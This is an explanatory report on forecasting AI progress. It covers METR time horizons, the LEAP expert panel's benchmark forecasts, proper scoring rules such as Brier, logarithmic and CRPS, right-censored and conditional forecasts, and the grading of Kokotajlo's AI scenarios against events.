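Progress also outpaced the METR trend, his main reason for doubt. METR's May results (at least 16 hours at 50% success and just over three hours at 80%) had already reached the levels the trend implied for December. Greenblatt had also expected AI companies' annualized revenue to be about $100 billion by the start of May 2027, but in April 2026 he guessed that revenue from general-purpose AI was already about that high.

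Some milestones arrived out of order. The timeline has AI rebuilding something as large as a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer) in October or November 2026. But by March, Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely alone, and Greenblatt had seen AI do 3 to 12 months' worth of work on software projects whose results were easy to check. The code was low quality, and AI still judged poorly what was worth doing. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he said he had expected AI to manage tasks about four times as long on this kind of work as on METR's tests, but the true figure seemed to be around 20 times. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

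The June milestone, a speedup of almost 3 times, is harder to judge because estimates of how much AI helps differ so much. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's median estimate for coding was 2 times, with 1.04 as something like a lower bound. An April survey of Anthropic's staff produced an average of 4. If the staff were right, Anthropic was ahead of the timeline. But Greenblatt warns that people naturally think about how long their present work would take without AI, when they have already shifted to work that suits AI. He prefers to ask how much faster people would need to work, without AI, to be equally productive. On that basis, the June figure looks out of reach.

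The autumn evidence is more favorable to Anthropic's prediction. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, and of AI's part in it, would mean a gain of roughly 70% from AI, about what Greenblatt expected from engineers working ten times as fast. But AI may also have helped with research, so the engineers were not necessarily working that fast. Still, Anthropic had not found AI working alone on any of its AI research in August, and the timeline has AI doing all of it only six months later.

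Anyone who started at 50% should also have lowered the figure simply because time has passed. Greenblatt noted that such a forecaster would presumably have put at least 25% on powerful AI arriving before October 2026. If October came without it, the chance of arrival by early 2027 would fall to (50 − 25) / 75, or 33%, before considering any other evidence. A forecaster who started at 6% has reason to go somewhat higher, because progress has been faster than the trends behind that figure. But Greenblatt's dates for automating AI research have stayed well beyond 2027, and the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* gives his median as 2031.

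These comparisons are limited because most of the milestones are Greenblatt's, not Anthropic's. Missing one could mean that Anthropic was wrong, or that it expected a different route, such as a sudden breakthrough late in 2026. The company did make one early prediction that outsiders could check. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Greenblatt believed that the 90% prediction had not come true. He also thought it was a poor milestone, because Anthropic's staff reported working only 20–40% faster at a time when AI was probably writing most of their code.

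People working backwards can also go wrong by subtracting one median date from another to find how long a step takes. In the earlier bookkeeping example, each step took one year with 60% probability or four years with 40%. The median date is one year away for the first step, closing the monthly accounts, and five years away for the second, getting insurance. Subtracting gives four years for insurance, but the median wait for it, once an AI can close the accounts, is only one year. The second median date is five years away because at least one of the two steps will probably take four years.

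Greenblatt's forecasts contain the same gap. One of his milestones is when a leading AI company would do better to fire everyone who works on AI research and development than to go back to the AI of 2020. A later one is AI that dominates top human experts. His medians for the two are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a wait of only about 1.75 years if the earlier milestone arrives before 2035. This is partly because he believes that if AI research is automated early, later progress will also be faster.

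### A panel with near and far dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts for several dates through surveys that began in June 2025 and are meant to be monthly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. For most quantities, respondents give a median and their 25th and 75th percentiles.

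Most questions in the first three surveys were about 2030 and 2040. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Experts expected AI's share of American electricity use to rise from 1% to 7% by 2030 and 12% by 2040. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

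Later surveys added nearer dates, and the table shows how the median expert's forecasts have fared on three tests.

| Measure, and date of survey | Near forecast | Far forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, late 2025 | 14% solved in 2026 | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
| METR's 80% time horizon, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 8 hours by 2030 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
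| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3, 2025 | Not given here | 75% by 2030 | Over 97% on the harder Tier 4 in September 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on it soon after the survey closed on December 20, 2025. That score exceeded the forecast for 2026 and matched the forecast for 2030. The Institute concluded that the question would resolve at 33% or more, even if later sets of problems proved harder.

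This was a smaller leap than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 hard problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. The best earlier models had solved one each, and between them they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts still underestimated progress, but their forecast for 2026 was too low by only about three problems.

The METR question has not been formally resolved, though the best result roughly doubled from 1.5 hours while the survey was open. The forecast for 2030 is more surprising, because going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 would take about one and a quarter doublings. That is one every two and a half to three years, compared with one every four months recently. The median superforecaster expected 8 hours by 2028, which also implies a sharp slowdown.

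The experts may not have meant to predict this slowdown. The median answers to different questions can come from different people, and some experts may have doubted that METR would find enough long tasks to measure an 8-hour horizon. But asking about both dates reveals the implied slowdown, so a forecaster can decide whether she believes it.

Repeating a question about a distant date also shows how opinions change before anyone knows the answer. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's answers changed by less than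 one level. These changes are small given that AI exceeded several of the panel's benchmark forecasts in the nine months between surveys, although a wrong forecast about a benchmark does not necessarily mean that the panel was wrong about AI's effect on society.

The LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. These figures are predicted shares of panelists, not probabilities that progress will be slow or rapid. An expert who was certain that 60% of panelists would choose moderate progress and 20% each of the others would answer "20%" for rapid progress, while being sure that most panelists would not choose it.

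### How long a period should be

Short periods give feedback sooner, but they leave less time for real differences to grow beyond measurement error. This makes it harder to tell, for example, whether METR's time horizon is doubling every four months or every seven.

| Length of period | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
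| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 |
| 9 months | 4.8 times | 2.4 times | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times | 2.4 |
| 24 months | 64 times | 10.8 times | 5.9 |

After one month, the two results would differ by less than 10%, which is smaller than some of METR's corrections. METR also doesn't test every model and may publish a result long after a model's release, so the answer to a monthly question would often depend on METR's workload. Questions about short periods also tend to be trivial, because forecasters can already see most of what will happen in the next few weeks.

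For METR's time-horizon measure, a period of six to nine months is long enough to be informative and short enough to finish before the tasks become too short to measure the horizon. A two-year period would separate the rates easily if METR could still measure them. But according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and at the faster rate even the 80% horizon would outgrow the present tasks by early 2027.

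Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They also argue that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy or national security in the late 2020s, and they would prefer to watch many indicators in real time, more as financial traders do. That makes sense for monitoring, but a forecaster learns little from a check unless enough has changed since the last one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median one-year forecast was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research, but this doesn't establish whether forecasts over longer periods would be as accurate.

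The periods can differ in length. A forecaster could use half-years until the end of 2027, single years until 2030 and five-year periods after that. She could divide the later periods when they get closer and she knows which tests will still be useful. For distant periods, it is safer to ask about things that won't saturate, such as electricity use, employment or the share of work that AI does.

### Periods without fixed dates

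A period can also end when AI reaches some level of capability, instead of on a calendar date. For example, a forecaster might estimate the time between an AI that replaces human programmers and one that replaces AI researchers. This suits theories in which each stage speeds up the next, because a delay in the first stage doesn't make every later prediction wrong. But people may disagree about when a period has begun.

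Uncertainty about the starting point can change a forecast's dates substantially. Lifland and colleagues use a simple model of coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, in which (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Going from an uplift of 1.04 to 4 therefore means growing from 0.04 to 3, a 75-fold increase that takes about 6.2 doublings. If each doubling took six months (an invented figure), two forecasters who disagreed only on whether present uplift is 1.04 or 4 would differ by about three years on when AI would reach any higher level.

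Computing power is a more objective way to mark periods. A period might end when someone completes a training run that uses ten times as much computing power as today's largest. If a chip shortage delayed that run, the period would last longer, so the forecast could be scored on what more computing power achieves rather than on how fast companies can buy it. 80,000 Hours reports that the world's supply of AI computing power is tripling every year. If the largest runs grew at the same rate, a tenfold increase would take about two years.

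But companies often keep the size of their training runs secret. Greenblatt had to guess how much computing power was used to train Claude Mythos Preview from what he knew of Anthropic's total supply. He also attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms, which would continue to improve during a long gap between larger runs. And a government can't plan a budget around a period with no known end. For most purposes, it is more practical to keep calendar deadlines and add conditional questions about capability, such as "If AI can replace a company's programmers by the end of 2028, will it be able to replace its AI researchers within another year?"

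### Why four checks are not four tests

Dividing a forecast into four periods gives four results, but they usually share causes. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. Each of her four half-yearly predictions has a 90% chance of coming true under fast progress and a 10% chance under slow progress, so each has a 50% chance overall. If the predictions were independent, all four would come true about 6% of the time. Because they all depend on the same rate of progress, the chance is about 33%.

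Getting all four right is therefore much less impressive than it seems. The first success raises the probability of fast progress from 50% to 90%, and the second raises it to almost 99%, so the last two add very little information.

The overlap is even greater when every prediction concerns the best result so far, because that result can't get worse. A single release, GPT-5.2, beat one year's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro and matched another year's. Greenblatt's reconstructed milestones all come from one compressed scenario, so a delay in the March milestone would probably delay the June and September ones too.

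A forecaster can reduce this overlap by asking how much a measure will grow within each period, starting from its level when the period begins. For example, "Will METR's 80% time horizon at least double between January 1 and July 1, 2027?" should resolve as "yes" if the horizon is doubling every four months and "no" if it is doubling every seven. A surprising model released in December would raise the starting level but would not decide the answer. A single cause, such as a chip shortage, could still affect successive periods, so the forecaster would also want to predict different measures, such as revenue or the share of research that AI does.

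## Rules for scoring dated and conditional forecasts

When a dated period ends, a forecaster can compare her probabilities with what happened. A scoring rule turns each forecast and outcome into a number, which she can average over many questions and compare with other people's averages. The two most common rules for yes-or-no questions use p, the probability she gave to the event:

Brier score = (1 − p)² if the event happens, p² if it doesn't

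Logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both penalties, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an accounting-software company will sell an AI bookkeeper by June 2027. If one does, her Brier score is 0.04 and her logarithmic score is 0.22. If none does, her scores are 0.64 and 1.61.

### Why honest forecasts score best

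A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. In 1950, Glenn Brier became the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

To see why Brier's rule works, suppose the forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. Her expected score is:

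q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if she reports p = q. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is (p − q) / (p × (1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the penalty is again lowest at p = q.

Simpler rules don't have this property. The table shows the scores a forecaster can expect from different reports if she believes an event has a 20% chance. The second column counts a forecast as a hit if it was on the right side of 50%. The third uses the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better in both columns.

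| Report | Hits | Probability given to the outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Infinite |
| 5% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 20% (her belief) | 80% | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance expects the same number of hits whether she reports 0%, 20% or 40%, so counting hits gives her no reason to report 20%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that statisticians call hit-counting proper but not strictly proper, because no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, but some do equally well. If AGI does not arrive by 2030, people who gave it 2% and 45% would each get one hit, since both forecasts were below 50%.

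The rule in the third column is worse, because the forecaster does best by reporting 0%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the roll of a fair die. Under that rule, someone who gives a six a 5% chance averages 0.80, while someone who gives the correct 17% averages only 0.72.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for extreme forecasts. If a forecaster gives a sudden takeoff 0.1% instead of 1%, and it happens, her Brier score rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, but her logarithmic score rises from 4.6 to 6.9. The logarithmic score is therefore better for unlikely events with serious consequences, though a single 0% forecast makes a forecaster's average infinite if the event happens. Metaculus avoids this by limiting forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two strictly proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited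 data, so whoever runs a comparison should choose the rule beforehand.

### Scoring a date

A timeline gives a probability for each of several periods. The ranked probability score, which *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) describes as a generalization of the Brier score, uses the cumulative probability at the end of each period:

Ranked probability score = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + … + (Fₙ − Oₙ)²

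Here Fᵢ is the forecast chance that the event happens by the end of period i, and Oᵢ is 1 if it has happened by then and 0 if it hasn't. Each term is the Brier score for one deadline.

The timeline for the AI bookkeeper's audit at the start of this report gave 25% by the end of 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2035 and 90% by 2050. If the AI passes in 2029, the timeline's ranked score is 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.1², or about 0.39. Suppose a rival gave 5%, 30%, 35% and 50% for the same deadlines. Both forecasts put 25% on 2029–2030, so they get the same logarithmic score. The rival's ranked score is about 1.17, three times as high, because she put most of the remaining probability much too late.

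Metaculus calls scores that use the whole distribution "global" and notes that they give forecasters credit for being close. It bases its own scores, however, on the logarithmic rule, which uses only the probability placed on the actual outcome. For AI timelines, credit for near misses seems right, since if AGI arrived in 2030, a government that had prepared for a 2031 arrival would be far better off than one that had prepared for 2060.

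The ranked score also depends on how someone divides the periods. Ten deadlines before 2030 and one afterwards would make the score mostly about the next few years. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids this by adding up the squared errors over every moment instead of at chosen deadlines:

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − O(s))² ds

F(s) is the forecast chance that the event has happened by time s, and O(s) changes from 0 to 1 when it happens. If time is measured in years, so is the score. If a forecaster names one date with certainty, her score is the size of her error. For example, if she says 2033 and the event comes in 2036, she scores 3. If she instead gives 2031 and 2037 a 50% chance each, she scores 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.5.

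This formula can give an infinite score to a forecaster who thinks the event may never happen. If she gives "never" a 10% chance and the event does happen, she is off by at least 10 percentage points in every later year, and these errors add up without limit. The sum therefore needs an end date, which is also necessary for scoring a forecast before the event happens.

### When the event has not happened yet

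Scorers cannot wait until 2100 to evaluate a forecast of AGI. If AGI has not arrived when they score the forecast, its arrival time is right-censored, which means they know only that it is later than the scoring date. They can then judge only the probability that the forecaster placed on the periods that have passed.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) show how to do this for forecasts of floods and strong winds in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They fix a cut-off date c, treat the event as "later than c" if it hasn't happened by then, and score only the part of the forecast before c. For the CRPS, they stop the sum at c. If there has been no event by c, the logarithmic score is −ln(1 − F(c)), the same as for a yes-or-no question about whether it would happen by c. If the event happened before c, they use the probability density the forecaster gave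 to the actual time.

Suppose a fast forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within one year, 50% within two and 70% within three. A slow forecaster gives 2%, 5% and 8%. The table uses yearly periods.

| What has happened | Logarithmic: fast | Logarithmic: slow | Ranked: fast | Ranked: slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI after two years | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.003 |
| No AGI after three years | 1.20 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.009 |
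| AGI arrives in the third year | 1.61 | 3.51 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The slow forecaster has a much better score after two years, but the evidence in her favour is weak. She gave what happened a 95% chance and the fast forecaster gave it 50%, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.9. The difference between their logarithmic scores, 0.64, is the natural logarithm of 1.9. A reader who thought both were equally likely to be right should now give the slow forecaster about a 66% chance of being right. If AGI arrives in the third year, the fast forecaster will have the better score.

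The scores after two years also don't depend on what either forecaster predicted for later years. Someone who gave 2% and 5% for the first two years but 90% for the third would have the same score as the slow forecaster. At this point, a long median therefore improves a forecaster's score only through the low probabilities it usually implies for the early years.

Scoring works even less well for forecasters who give only a single date. Taggart and colleagues show that a median can still be scored after censoring, but a median beyond the cut-off receives no penalty if the event hasn't happened by then. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, for example, medians of 2033 and 2060 would both get perfect scores. They also prove that no comparable method exists for a mean date, because the mean depends on how late the latest possible dates are.

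Grading only the predictions whose events have already happened can favour forecasters who expect events too soon. Taggart and colleagues show this with 10,000 simulated products that fail after a random number of months. One forecaster had the best information and used it correctly. Another had the same information but always expected failures too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed, and the second forecaster scored better on those alone (0.24 against 0.32, where lower is better). When the researchers included every product, with a cut-off at six months, the first forecaster scored better (0.23 against 0.28). A reviewer who checks only the AI milestones that have been reached will similarly favour whoever predicted them earliest.

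*Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a plausible fix that later researchers showed is not a proper scoring rule, although the paper claimed it was. It uses the full CRPS for events that have happened by the cut-off, and only the part of the CRPS up to the cut-off for the rest. The forecast for the period after the cut-off therefore affects the score only when the event happened before the cut-off, so a forecaster does best by claiming that any event that hasn't happened by then will happen immediately afterwards.

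Even with a valid scoring rule, the choice of cut-off can change which forecaster scores better. In the same simulation, a well-informed forecaster who expected failures too late scored better than a less informed but well-calibrated one at six months, but worse at twelve. Someone who chooses the cut-off after seeing the results can therefore sometimes decide which forecaster wins.

Observation may also end at an unplanned time. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) extend the method to such cases in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, but they assume that the time when observation ends carries no further information about when the event would have happened. This assumption fails when a question on METR's time horizon ends because METR has run out of long tasks, since fast progress exhausts those tasks.

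Questions with a deadline have a related bias. "Will AGI arrive before 2035?" can resolve as "yes" at any time but as "no" only in 2035. Metaculus averages a forecaster's scores over the whole planned life of a question. If the average covered only the days before an early "yes", forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts towards the end. Metaculus therefore scores each day between an early answer and the planned closing date as zero.

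This bias may partly explain why AI seems to outpace forecasts. GPT-5.2 reached the expert panel's 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro in late 2025, which immediately showed that the panel had been too cautious. If the panel's 2030 forecast for some other measure was too optimistic, nobody will be sure until 2030. Forecasts whose deadlines have passed give a fairer picture.

### Forecasts with a condition

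The 60% chance of insurance in the bookkeeping story applies only if a software company is already selling an AI bookkeeper. If no company ever sells one, nobody can score the forecast. Conditional forecasts are common in scenarios because every branch of a scenario tree needs them, and most branches never happen.

The usual way to score a conditional forecast is to count only the branch whose condition occurs. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion in market value. Forecasters gave this a 56% chance if Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reached 5% of the market, and 44% if it didn't. If Bing fell short and Alphabet still dropped below $1 trillion, Metaculus would score the 44% like any other forecast (a Brier score of 0.31) and ignore the 56%.

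Forecasters still get the best expected score under this rule by reporting what they believe, but they have little incentive to forecast carefully on an unlikely branch. Reporting 5% when they believe 20% adds 0.0225 to their expected penalty if the branch occurs, but only about 0.0002 overall if the branch has a 1% chance of occurring. The rule can also fail when forecasts influence whether the condition is met. An adviser who makes a reckless prediction about the effects of strict AI regulation might persuade the government not to regulate, and then nobody would score her prediction.

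Scoring the joint probabilities makes forecasters answer for the condition as well. The bookkeeping writer gave an 80% chance that the agent would go on sale and 60% for insurance if it did. She therefore gave 48% to an insured agent, 32% to an uninsured one and 20% to no agent. If no agent goes on sale, her logarithmic score is −ln(0.2), or 1.61. If an insured one does, it is:

−ln(0.48) = −ln(0.8) − ln(0.6) = 0.22 + 0.51 = 0.73

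The joint score is the score for the condition plus the score for the branch that occurred. A scenario writer therefore still takes a penalty when her first step fails, even if everything else depended on it. The 60% remains untested, though, under any scoring rule.

The logarithmic score suits this purpose better than the Brier score. If no agent goes on sale, the Brier score, which sums the squared errors over the three outcomes, is 0.97. It would be 1.16 if the writer had put insurance at 90% instead of 60%, even though nothing had happened that could show which probability was better.

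If the forecast came from a formal model, a third remedy is to rerun the model with the inputs that actually occurred. Suppose that in a model, METR's time horizon doubles whenever developers' computing power doubles. The modeller expects computing power to double twice in a year, so she predicts that the horizon will grow from 4 hours to 16. A chip shortage allows only one doubling, and the horizon reaches 8 hours. Her forecast was wrong, but the model gives 8 hours when she reruns it with the computing power developers really had, so the error was in the input. Climate scientists have tested old climate models in a similar way.

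The modeller must freeze her equations before the outcome is known, or she could adjust them until they fit. A story without equations can't be run again, because its writer would be composing a new one. The score from the second run shouldn't replace the original score, since anyone who relied on the forecast also needed its computing power forecast to be right.

Epidemiologists have tried scoring conditional scenarios on a large scale. The American COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections in 2021 and 2022, nearly all with four scenarios, which for example combined high or low vaccination with a more or less contagious variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared the projections with what happened. It dropped the weeks after an unforeseen variant had taken over, then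 kept only the scenarios whose assumptions were closest to reality. This left 292 scenario-weeks, or 31% of the total.

In those weeks, the combined projections had errors 39% to 58% lower than a naive forecast that cases, hospital admissions and deaths would stay at their current level. But they did worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, which could use much newer data. The combined projections' 95% intervals contained the true figure about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for the median single model. If the models had been good and the selection sound, the selected scenarios should have had the best scores, but they did in only 57% of comparisons. In the rest, projections were sometimes accurate for the wrong reasons.

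Howerton and colleagues admit that choosing the closest scenarios afterwards may have favoured the Hub, because its rivals had only one forecast each. They suggest rerunning the models with the observed inputs as a better test. Similarly, someone who publishes four AI scenarios and later presents the one that came closest has an advantage over someone who published only one.

### How little one outcome proves

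Suppose an event has a true chance of 20%. One forecaster says 20% and another says 5%. On a single question, the worse forecaster has an 80% chance of getting the better score, because the lower forecast scores better if the event doesn't happen. The better forecaster's advantage appears only over many questions.

The calculation starts with the difference between their Brier scores, taking the worse forecaster's penalty minus the better one's:

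If the event happens: 0.95² − 0.8² = 0.9025 − 0.64 = 0.2625

If it doesn't: 0.05² − 0.2² = 0.0025 − 0.04 = −0.0375

Average difference = 0.2 × 0.2625 + 0.8 × (−0.0375) = 0.0225

The difference takes only two values, which are 0.3 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.3 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12. That is more than five times the average difference. Over n independent questions, the standard error (the typical chance error in the average) is 0.12 / √n. For the average difference to equal two standard errors:

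0.0225 = 2 × 0.12 / √n

n = (0.24 / 0.0225)² ≈ 114

Even with 114 questions, the comparison would be inconclusive about half the time, because chance would put the observed difference below two standard errors. Exceeding that threshold 80% of the time would take about 230 questions. Using the logarithmic score lowers the 114 to about 80, because it gives a 5% forecast a larger penalty when the event happens. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Nikos Bosse likewise found that a real difference in skill can go undetected more than half the time, even with 100 questions.

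When one forecaster states the true chance p and the other is wrong by d, the same steps give a general formula for the Brier score:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

If one forecaster correctly says 70% and another says 60%, it takes 336 questions to tell them apart. If one correctly says 90% and the other says 10%, the formula gives only about two questions, though it is unreliable for such small numbers. Two people with opposed views of AI can therefore learn something from a handful of questions if they choose the ones they disagree on most.

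All of this assumes that the questions are independent. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, then n questions provide only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 114 questions are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. Adding more questions can never raise that equivalent number above 1 / r, which is 20 here, so no number of such questions would be enough to separate 20% from 5%.

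This is a serious problem for AI forecasts, since nearly all of them depend on the overall pace of progress. Adding questions from unrelated fields can help. If the questions come in independent groups of six, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group, the forecasters need 114 × (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 400 questions in 67 groups. That may be enough to show that someone is a good forecaster in general, but not that she is good at forecasting AI.

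### Scoring a story

A narrative scenario contains predictions, but its writer rarely states them as questions with probabilities. Someone has to extract them before they can be scored, and the extraction method matters as much as the scoring rule.

Scorers should extract a scenario's claims before anyone knows the outcomes. A reader who goes through a 2025 story in 2028 will notice the striking successes and may pass over vague or dull sentences that turned out wrong. It's better for two people to list the claims separately soon after publication, reconcile their lists, and publish the result with a deadline and a resolution rule for each claim. They should include claims about what would stay the same.

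The writer should give each claim a probability. Without one, a scorer can't tell a confident prediction from a detail added to make the scenario vivid. If the writer refuses, a scorer could ask several readers what probabilities the scenario implies, but the answers would depend partly on who was asked. Some graders instead estimate a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario described. This is useful when a scenario has the right events in the wrong years.

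The claims also need weights, because a product release matters less than the loss of a profession. This invented example compares a story about bookkeeping with a forecast based on simple trends.

| Claim, by the end of 2028 | Weight | Story | Trend | Result | Brier: story | Brier: trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent closes monthly accounts | 2 | 80% | 40% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Agent learns from clients' corrections | 1 | 90% | 50% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.25 |
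| Insurer covers its mistakes | 4 | 48% | 20% | No | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Large firms halve their trainee intake | 3 | 40% | 10% | No | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The story wins by 0.11 to 0.17 with equal weights, but the trend wins by 0.12 to 0.15 with the weights in the table. Both sets of weights are defensible, so a scorer who chose between them after 2028 could choose the winner. Claims with a common cause should share a weight, or a story with ten details about one product launch will be rewarded ten times for one success. Metaculus usually lowers the weight of highly correlated questions in its tournaments for a similar effect.

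A score of 0.15 means little without a baseline. The minimum baseline is a simple trend line, because a scenario that scores no better than that has added nothing to the forecast. A rival scenario is a harder test, but the list of forecasts to be scored must then draw equally on both scenarios. If the list comes from only one, its writer has chosen all the subjects, probably those she had thought about most.

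Independent judges should settle the claims without knowing which story each came from. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how often judges make mistakes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, they used AI agents to write and then settle 1,499 questions about current affairs. An expert who checked 100 of the answers, at 13 minutes each, found four errors. Three of the 100 questions should have been cancelled because the required data were unavailable.

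Agreement between judges can also be misleading. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of the same AI model as judges, two of them with identical instructions. Those two disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third on about 100. None of the three would have cancelled any questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking the source. Human judges from one research group, with similar views on AI, may also share blind spots.

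Scoring a story is mainly useful for finding which parts of it failed. In the example, the technology arrived as the writer expected, but the insurers and employers didn't respond as she had predicted. Even a careful protocol can't show that a writer is skilled, because one story yields at most a few dozen related claims. For claims too far in the future to settle, researchers have tried intersubjective scoring, in which forecasters predict one another's judgments.

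### Judging scenarios by the decisions they improve

Scenario planners can object that exploratory scenarios should be judged by whether they lead to better decisions, which none of these methods measures. On this view, a scenario that never comes true may improve decisions more than an accurate forecast does, just as a fire drill can be useful even if the building never burns down.

The COVID-19 projections partly support this. Howerton and colleagues report that two rounds gave an important warning of the Delta wave, although they missed its timing and size and had the worst scores of any period. Two later rounds directly informed the decision to recommend a new booster to a wide range of ages. For that decision, officials needed to know the difference between the projections with and without boosters, which can be right even when both projections are too high. But Howerton and colleagues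 did not measure whether the projections improved decisions, and they say this would take separate studies.

Accuracy and usefulness are also more closely linked than the objection suggests. Taggart and colleagues show that some scores directly measure the quality of simple decisions. Suppose a tax authority will rewrite its rules if the median date for AI bookkeepers is less than three years away. An error in the median matters only if it puts the date on the wrong side of that threshold. Averaging the loss from such mistakes over all possible thresholds gives a standard score for medians. The objection has more force when people use a scenario to think of options they had overlooked, because no accuracy score measures that benefit.

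Usefulness is harder to demonstrate than accuracy, however. Officials may be right that a scenario changed their thinking, but the change could have been for the worse. A vivid story about an AI takeover might lead a government to spend too much on that danger and neglect a more likely one. Good results don't prove that a scenario was useful either, since a bad decision can turn out well by luck.

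Convincing evidence would need a record of what the planners intended before they read the scenario, and a comparison with similar planners who didn't read it. Researchers could randomly give some teams a scenario, some a plain forecast, and some neither, with the same amount of planning time for all. Judges who don't know what each team received could rate the plans, or the researchers could give every team the same simulated crisis. The teams with plain forecasts matter most, because extra time and attention might improve anyone's plans.

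Such a trial would have to be large. If scenarios raised the share of teams with a good plan from 50% to 60%, each group would need about 200 teams for the difference to equal two standard errors. Students would be easier to recruit than senior officials, but a result from students might not apply to a ministry, where the people who read the scenario often don't make the decision.

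## Grading AI 2027 and its predecessor against events

Daniel Kokotajlo has written two scenarios that give dates for future AI developments, "What 2026 Looks Like" (August 2021) and *AI 2027* (April 2025). Enough time has passed for people to start grading both.

### The 2021 story

"What 2026 Looks Like" has an entry for each year from 2022 to 2026. In it, companies turn language models into chatbots for the public and spend $100 million or more on a single training run, and the United States restricts exports of AI chips to China. Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but OpenAI hired him a year later, which limited what he could say in public. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

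The blogger Scott Alexander judged AI 2027's predecessor very favorably in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He thought someone who didn't check the date could take the earlier post for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years." The table shows three of the earlier post's misses.

| Event | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| The United States restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | October 2022 |
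| AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts | 2025 | Late 2022 |
| AI propaganda becomes a powerful force | By the mid-2020s | Weaker than he feared |

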